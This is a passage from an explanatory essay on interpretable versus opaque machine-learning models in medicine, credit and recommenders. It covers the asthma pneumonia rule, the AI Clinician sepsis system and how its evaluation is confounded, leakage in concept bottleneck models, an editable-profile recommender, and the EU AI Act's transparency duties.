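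Defenders of opaque models argue instead that the fault lay in asking a question the data couldn't answer. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, but the hospital wanted to know who would die without admission. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This is a good diagnosis, but someone still had to notice the problem, and they did so by reading a rule.

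### Judging a model by its results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they thought this would prevent it from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. If medicine accepts treatments because they work, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate model because nobody can explain it, and using a less accurate one means more missed diagnoses.

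Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, partly support this position. They review how explanation techniques can fail for individual patients. Without suitable techniques, they recommend rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that readers tend to interpret explanations as causal. They may then trust a poor model because its explanation sounds right, or dismiss a good one because its explanation conflicts with what they know.

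Like Ghassemi and colleagues, Rudin distrusts explanations added afterwards. But Rudin concludes that critical uses need a different model, while Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that they need better tests.

Researchers have tested two warning systems for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, without needing to understand how the models worked. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a study of one system, TREWS, which combines many decision trees, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. This wasn't a randomised comparison, so part of the difference may come from which patients got a fast response. The other system, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in wide use when independent researchers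 found that it detected only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right.

But the asthma rule would have passed many such tests. It was true of the hospital's records, so checking the model on more patients from the same hospital would have confirmed it. Only a study in which the model's scores affected who was admitted could have revealed the danger, and that study would have put asthmatic patients at risk. Validation therefore has to test what happens when people act on the output, which is much more expensive than measuring accuracy.

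The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Aspirin is always the same molecule, but a company can retrain a model every month, and a trial of the old version doesn't cover the new one.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a test case for both positions. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, so a system that learned it from past cases could be very valuable.

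Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, say their system uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the best final result. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks. The system used clustering to assign each block to one of 750 states and learned a recommended dose of each treatment.

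In simplified form, a method of this kind values a combination of doses a in state s as

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

P is how often patients in the records moved from s to state s′ after those doses, and V is the chance of survival from s′ if the best doses follow. Suppose one combination of doses led to a state with 90% survival in 60% of cases and to a state with 50% survival in the other 40%. Its value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Another combination that led to each state half the time has a value of 0.70, so the system recommends the first.

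The system's recommendations could fit in a table with 750 rows. But the rows come from clustering, so "state 412" has no descriptive name, and a doctor would have to study the patients assigned to it to guess what they have in common. Even a small, completely open model can rely on learned concepts that nobody has named.

The developers held back 20% of their data for validation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality in these data was significantly lower when doctors' doses had matched the system's suggestions, and infers that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians". The result can't support that conclusion. Suppose that doses make no difference, and that 5% of mildly ill patients and 25% of severely ill ones die. If 80% of the patients whose doses matched are mildly ill, 9% of that group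 die. If only 40% of the other patients are mildly ill, 17% of that group die. Following the system would seem to nearly halve mortality even though it had no effect.

Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for what a doctor saw and never wrote down. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, say that learned policies for sepsis face "a severe evaluation challenge", which they attribute to poor understanding of the disease. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that such models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%, but calls the influence of treatments on individual patients "largely unknowable".

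The AI Clinician could easily contain its own version of the asthma rule, and reading the table might not reveal it. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew the right answer. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians who had the same information about a patient prescribed widely different doses. If the table recommended less fluid and more vasopressor for state 412, they would have no agreed standard for judging whether that was an insight or a mistake. Readable models help people catch errors that contradict what they know, so these models help least where knowledge is poor, which is also where a learned policy has the most to offer.

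Physicians in the simulation made the final decision themselves, but they changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the system's suggestion. A system can therefore strongly influence treatment even when a doctor is formally in charge.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards they had defined in advance. Such a check can be done without naming the 750 states, but it covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Three of the assessors had helped develop the system.

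There is still little prospective evidence. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a "passive evaluation" of the system in working conditions. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, planned to run the system in real time in intensive care with 64 participants and finish in June 2023. A copy of its registration from June 2026 lists its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists outcomes that include whether clinicians consider a dose appropriate and whether they would change their prescription because of it. These outcomes measure clinicians' reactions and don't show whether more patients survive. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment as retrospective and "hypothesis-generating".

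A randomised trial of the AI Clinician is feasible. If the system reduced mortality from 13% to 5%, a trial with about 200 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a reduction to 11% would require about 4,100 in each arm. Even in the larger trial, a type of patient that makes up 1% of the total would account for only about 41 patients per arm. If the system doubled mortality among these patients, about 11 would die instead of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If validated outcomes are the standard for use, the AI Clinician doesn't yet meet it, and passing such a trial would still leave small hidden groups of patients unprotected.

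### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model tries to combine a neural network's accuracy with reasons that people can read. It works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first network, g, turns the input x into values for a list of concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, makes the prediction from those values alone. A credit model of this type might reduce thousands of bank transactions to "irregular income", "high debt" and "recent missed payment", and base its decision only on these three. If the model wrongly records a recent missed payment, an employee can correct that value and immediately see whether the decision changes.

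The weakness is leakage, in which a named concept's value also carries information that none of the named concepts describes. The value is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose training g and f together produces these values for "irregular income", and the unnamed unit from the earlier credit example also helps predict default.

| Applicant | Value for "irregular income" | Rounded |
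|---|---|---|
| Regular income, unit inactive | 0.10 | No |
| Regular income, unit active | 0.20 | No |
| Irregular income, unit inactive | 0.80 | Yes |
| Irregular income, unit active | 0.90 | Yes |

The concept is right every time when rounded to yes or no, so an auditor who checks it against payslips will find no errors. But if f lowers the score as the unrounded value rises, everyone for whom the unit is active gets a lower score than others with the same kind of income. The refusal letter might cite irregular income, and the applicant would have no way to discover that the unit had also lowered their score.

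Rounding the values before passing them to f stops this leak but not every leak. If the unit is active for 1% of applicants, g could label all of them as having irregular incomes, whatever their payslips show, and the concept would still be at least 99% accurate. It is safer to train f on the true concepts and train g separately to predict them, because training then doesn't reward g for encoding other information. Auditors can also test for leakage by checking whether the model's concept values predict defaults better than the true concepts do. If they do, the values contain information beyond the named concepts.

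Closing the leaks can make a model less accurate, because a strict bottleneck can't use information that predicts default but is missing from the named concepts. Some of a leaky model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from the leak.

### A recommender with an editable profile

Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, applied a similar idea to recommenders, with a short text in place of a list of concepts. Their system, CCBR, works as follows:

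1. A model describes each item in words from its image, audio or trailer, without seeing its title.
2. A language model summarises the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into a profile of that user's tastes.
3. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector, which training aligns with the user's vector in an ordinary recommender.
4. A copy of that recommender's scoring stage, adjusted for the text, ranks the items.

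Users can read the profile and change it. Öncel and colleagues tried this with seven ordinary collaborative filtering recommenders, which learn from which users chose which items. They measured accuracy by NDCG@100, which gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list of 100. The table shows the best score of each type.

| Data | Best ordinary recommender | Best with editable profile | Loss |
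|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (H&M) | 0.270 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Music (Million Song Dataset) | 0.462 | 0.338 | 27% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.515 | 0.496 | 4% |

On this measure, the editable version was less accurate than the recommender it was built on in all 21 comparisons, by between 3% and 32%. It beat TEARS, an earlier system with editable text, in all six comparisons. Öncel and colleagues call the loss insignificant overall, which is hard to accept for music. Rudin's second step therefore seems to fail for at least some behavioural data, where records of which songs people played together contain more information than a description of the songs can. But a text profile is only one way to make a recommender readable, and another might lose less accuracy.

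To test whether the profile influences the recommendations, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add or remove one concept at a time, such as a film genre. Removing a genre clearly reduced its share of the top 20 films. Adding one worked well for some genres and less well for others. A more natural edit, changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", was unreliable. Only a version trained on profiles that mentioned dislikes consistently recommended less horror after this change. A user of the standard version could state a dislike in plain English and still get horror recommendations.

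This design gives leakage less opportunity than a bottleneck trained in one piece, because the language model that writes the profile isn't rewarded for accurate recommendations, so its training doesn't encourage it to hide signals in the text. But training does adjust the encoder that reads the profile, and the encoder may learn to associate the word "cosy" with an unrelated purchase. The user can therefore read the whole profile without knowing how the system interprets it. The system can also replace the text with a vector from the user's past choices, which Öncel and colleagues say improves accuracy, but then the profile on the screen doesn't determine the recommendations.

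### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, stops well short of requiring interpretable models. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy and limitations.
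- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop it.
- **Article 86** entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

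A lender could comply with all three while using a neural network full of unnamed concepts, as long as its staff could interpret the scores and applicants received a meaningful account of the decision. The Act doesn't require the lender to check whether a simpler model would have done as well, which even the weaker of Rudin's two proposals would reveal.

The Act also covers few recommenders.

| System | High-risk? | Explanation under Article 86? |
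|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes, except to detect fraud | Yes |
| Targeting job advertisements or ranking applicants | Generally yes | Yes, for decisions with significant effects |
| Treatment recommender that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes, under the Act as adopted | No |
| Ordinary video feed or shop | No | No |

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the list of high-risk uses in the AI Act's third annex, but the final Act left them out. TikTok's feed therefore falls mainly under the Digital Services Act. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only for uses on that list, and medical devices become high-risk by a different route. So a patient whose doctor followed the AI Clinician would have no right to an explanation under this article, although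 a person refused a loan would.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 to products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, people in CK's position must rely mainly on the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions, which applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing.
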